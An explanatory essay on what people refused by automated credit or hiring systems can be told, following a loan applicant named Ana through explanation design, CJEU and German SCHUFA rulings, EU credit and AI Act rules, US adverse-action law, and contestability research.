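Ana's bank could give her most of what she needs in a few lines: "Our records show an income of €1,800, a stable job and one recent default. You would have got the loan without the default, or with €2,250 a month in the same job." Although this leaves out the score and the formula, Ana can see which entry she may need to dispute and that the €2,250 figure depends on her keeping her job. The bank could link to the table of minimum incomes for anyone who wants more detail.

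Caseworkers may need information about the system as a whole as well as the case in front of them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without professional experience made mock parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with an added explanation about fairness. As the title states, the explanations improved fairness, which an experiment measuring only accuracy or trust would have missed.

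### Letting people ask questions

If a bank lets Ana ask questions, it doesn't have to guess what she wants to know. Suppose she is considering the job at €2,300 a month. A letter is unlikely to cover that case, but an assistant connected to the loan program could enter the new details and tell her that she would be refused again. The assistant has to run the program to get the answer, because a language model's own account of what the program would do may be convincing but false.

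Conversation can also make people too trusting. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that people could question about an AI's advice. Participants who scored better on a test of which inputs mattered also made better decisions with the AI. But increases in understanding and trust partly explained why people relied on the AI too much. Those who found the explanations useful were more willing to accept good advice, but also more likely to give up their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

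One remedy is for the system to ask the questions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests making people consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. Other designs ask people for their own decision first. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested such designs with nutrition advice. Participants who enjoy mental effort generally did better at the task than those who do not, although they liked and trusted these designs less than simple explanations. A bank could require its loan officers to work this way, but making a refused applicant pass a test before seeing the reasons would be harder to justify.

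## What does the law require people to be told about an automated decision?

What Ana can find out about her refusal depends on where she lives and who made the decision. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and two newer laws also cover decisions that people make with a machine's help. In the United States, the main rules apply to credit. Each law requires the organisation to answer a different set of questions.

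| Law | What does the system do in general? | Why did it give this result? | What would have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Required | Required | One acceptable way to explain the result |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Required ("logic") | Required | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Only the system's role in the procedure | Main elements of the decision | Not mentioned |
| US credit law | Not required | Main reasons for a refusal | Not required |

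### How the system works in general

When an organisation collects personal data for automated decisions, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require it to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, along with a copy of their data. Ana's bank could probably meet the requirement to explain its logic with the table of minimum incomes.

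These duties depend on Article 22, which concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

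The word "solely" made it possible for companies to avoid the rule. A bank could say an employee made the final decision, and the credit agency that supplied the score could say it had made no decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in the lender's decision.

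For years, scholars also disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. The words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the right exists, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued the same year that it does not.

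### Why it refused this person

A case about a phone contract worth €10 a month settled the question. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

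An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. But the Vienna authority that should have enforced the ruling decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

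The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the automated decision-making mechanism and its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The company also cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated.

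The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A surrogate that gets Ana's case wrong does not describe the procedure the bank applied to her, even if it is easy to read. The CJEU also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the favorable score it had sent CK.

However, the judgment does not require companies to give people the expert's list of comparison scores. CK can use her general right of access to check her data for errors, but she may need a regulator or a court to check whether the explanation is correct.

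Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law normally denied people access in such cases. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot make denying access the general rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

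### The SCHUFA rulings

In 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, treated SCHUFA's scoring formula as a trade secret. Janal (2026) writes in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that even after the CJEU's judgments, most German civil courts kept their old position and found new arguments for it.

The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, with four rulings on claims against SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the agency had already told the claimants what data it held, which scores it had sent to companies in the past year and how risky it considered each type of data. The types include past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had turned all this into a score. A higher court in Dresden had largely agreed with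 them, and SCHUFA appealed.

SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the Dresden court has to hear the cases again. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed these ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a secret. For Ana, "defaults: high risk" would presumably not be enough, since she would also need to know how much her default counted compared with her income.

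To get this explanation, a person has to show that the score decided the outcome, which is difficult without access to the bank's files. The judges made this easier. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal (Hubrig 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*). In their judgments, the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked consumers for too much proof.

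Hubrig objects that people get the full explanation only after the score has harmed them. Someone who plans to apply for a loan next year cannot demand to know now how SCHUFA will weigh their data. Rijo reports that the judges even doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only to inform consumers themselves. But a careful person would look at that score before applying.

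The ruling makes sense if the only purpose of an explanation is to contest a decision. It does much less for people who want to plan ahead, which was half of Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation. The GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, since it requires information about the logic "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers.

Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing its old scores with one that uses twelve criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. But Hubrig points out that the rulings interpret the GDPR, so they matter for other scoring systems too.

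### When a person makes the final decision

At most of the banks in the ECB's workshops, models only support a human decision, so the GDPR's right may not apply unless the score effectively determines the outcome. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, avoids this problem by covering any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data.

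According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), applicants can request human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express their point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. A directive works through national laws, so the details may differ between countries.

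The directive also restricts the data lenders may use. It requires assessments to use "relevant and accurate information" about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances (quoted in Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). Researchers have tried scoring people by their social networks. If an explanation revealed that a lender had done this, the applicant could object to the decision on legal grounds without showing that the model had made a mistake.

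Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including hiring. Suppose a company rejects Nora's job application on the basis of output from a "high-risk" AI system. If the rejection significantly affects her and she considers that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To understand the system's role, Nora would need to know whether the recruiter followed the score, overruled it or never looked at it. Methods like SHAP cannot show this, because they describe only the model.

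Article 86 may add little for borrowers. It applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. This seems right for an ordinary consumer loan like Ana's. But because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 might still apply where the directive gives people less, for example on a loan it does not cover.

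It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so the right may have nothing to apply to until December 2027. For now, a rejected job applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

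### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. The lender cannot say only that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

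American regulators' official commentary on Regulation B suggests how to get reasons from a scoring system. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The lender can also use the average for all applicants. Either average serves as a baseline for attribution, as in SHAP, which was developed decades later.

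The baseline matters as much here as it does for SHAP. Suppose everyone who only just got a loan from Ana's bank had €2,000 a month, no stable job and no default. Compared with them, Ana loses four points for her lower income and far more for her default, so the notice would list the default first. But if they all had €2,250, a stable job and one default, Ana would fall short only on income, by nine points. The notice could then leave out the default, and she would have no reason to check whether it was hers. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives her some protection by entitling her to a free copy of her credit report if the report contributed to the refusal.

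Complex models do not assign a fixed number of points to each factor, so lenders need another way to rank the inputs. Under the commentary, lenders may use any method that produces substantially similar results. Shapley values are one option, but Shanklin and colleagues showed that a notice based on them can leave out the most useful correction.

American notices can also be brief. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, "length of residence" is specific enough. Ana's notice might therefore list her income and her default without mentioning that €2,250 would have been enough.

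In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. The Bureau said lenders could not use a model too opaque for them to give specific reasons, and could not tick the closest item on a sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it, but they and applicants now have less official guidance on what counts as specific when a model uses hundreds of unusual inputs.

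Outside credit, what people must be told depends largely on the state. A law that Colorado passed in 2024 would have required companies to give the main reasons for harmful AI-assisted decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, and to let people correct their data and appeal. The legislature postponed it before it took effect. A newer law, SB 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

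### What would have changed the result

None of these laws clearly obliges a bank to tell Ana what would have got her the loan. The CJEU came closest when it said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This allows companies to use counterfactual explanations but does not require them to.

It also should not let a company choose any counterfactual it likes, because the same judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. If Ana's bank told her only about the €2,250, it would at least have to add a list of the data it used about her.

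In April 2025, a German regional court went further and ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data, what the claimant's score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Other courts may not follow this judgment because it is first-instance and predates the October 2026 rulings.

An advantage of the order is that SCHUFA cannot choose which items to mention, but it is less clear how to carry it out. Ana's score without the default is 56. To calculate her score without her income, though, someone has to choose a replacement value. She scores −5 if the replacement is zero and 35 if it is €2,000. A court that wants comparable answers would have to specify the replacement, as researchers do when they switch off part of a neural network.

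### Does the information let someone contest a decision?

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest. If they are right, an explanation that doesn't help people contest a decision doesn't serve its main purpose.

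In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations fail to help people contest decisions. They distinguish contesting a decision, which means challenging it as wrong, from seeking recourse, which means accepting it and asking how to get a different one. They judge decisions by the organisation's own standards, so a bank that wants to lend to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying has made a mistake if it refuses someone whose data imply a 95% chance.

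People usually look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with a stable job, one default and an income of €2,240 a month, and says that €2,250 would have been enough. The applicant may feel that someone earning €10 more should get the same answer. If they are right, the bank is wrong about one of the two, but the mistake could be lending to the person with €2,250.

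Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and anchors. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Such a result can show that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applicant, but not that they are wrong for this one. The same applies to anchors, rules that nearly always give the same decision for similar cases. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is a weak reason to reverse a decision. Common sense can also be wrong, since very high incomes, for example, sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

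They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- *Wrong data.* If Ana can prove that the default belongs to a stranger, and the program gives her 56 points without it, the bank has to admit the mistake or question its own model. To find such errors, people need to see their data and to try out a limited number of alternative inputs.
- *Facts the model ignored.* A student whom software accuses of cheating could show a professor earlier drafts. Ana might show that she missed the payment while she was in hospital and has since paid in full. The loan rule has no input for this, so a person would have to consider it.
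- *Disagreement between equally good models.* Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and seven refuse Ana while three approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong about her.

Three of the ten models disagree with the other seven about Ana, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the three models that approve her may be the mistaken ones. But the disagreement does show that the decision depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case again.

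Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover presenting new facts, and under Recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They acknowledge that companies would face extra costs and might have to reveal commercially valuable information. Showing Ana her three inputs and running the program again would cost almost nothing, and a bank that uses decision trees could train ten of them fairly cheaply, but considering new facts takes an employee's time in every case.

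Even given these results, counterfactual explanations can still be useful for contesting a decision. If Ana is told "Without the default, you would have got the loan", she learns that it is worth looking for proof that the default is not hers. The statement alone does not show that the refusal was wrong, but with that proof she has everything she needs to contest it.

Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use. For example, a 55-year-old who is refused a loan gains little from hearing that age contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that a 50-year-old would have got the loan. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification of the decision.

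A justification would help people challenge the rule itself, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. But people would still need the description. The 55-year-old can complain of age discrimination only after learning that the model used age.
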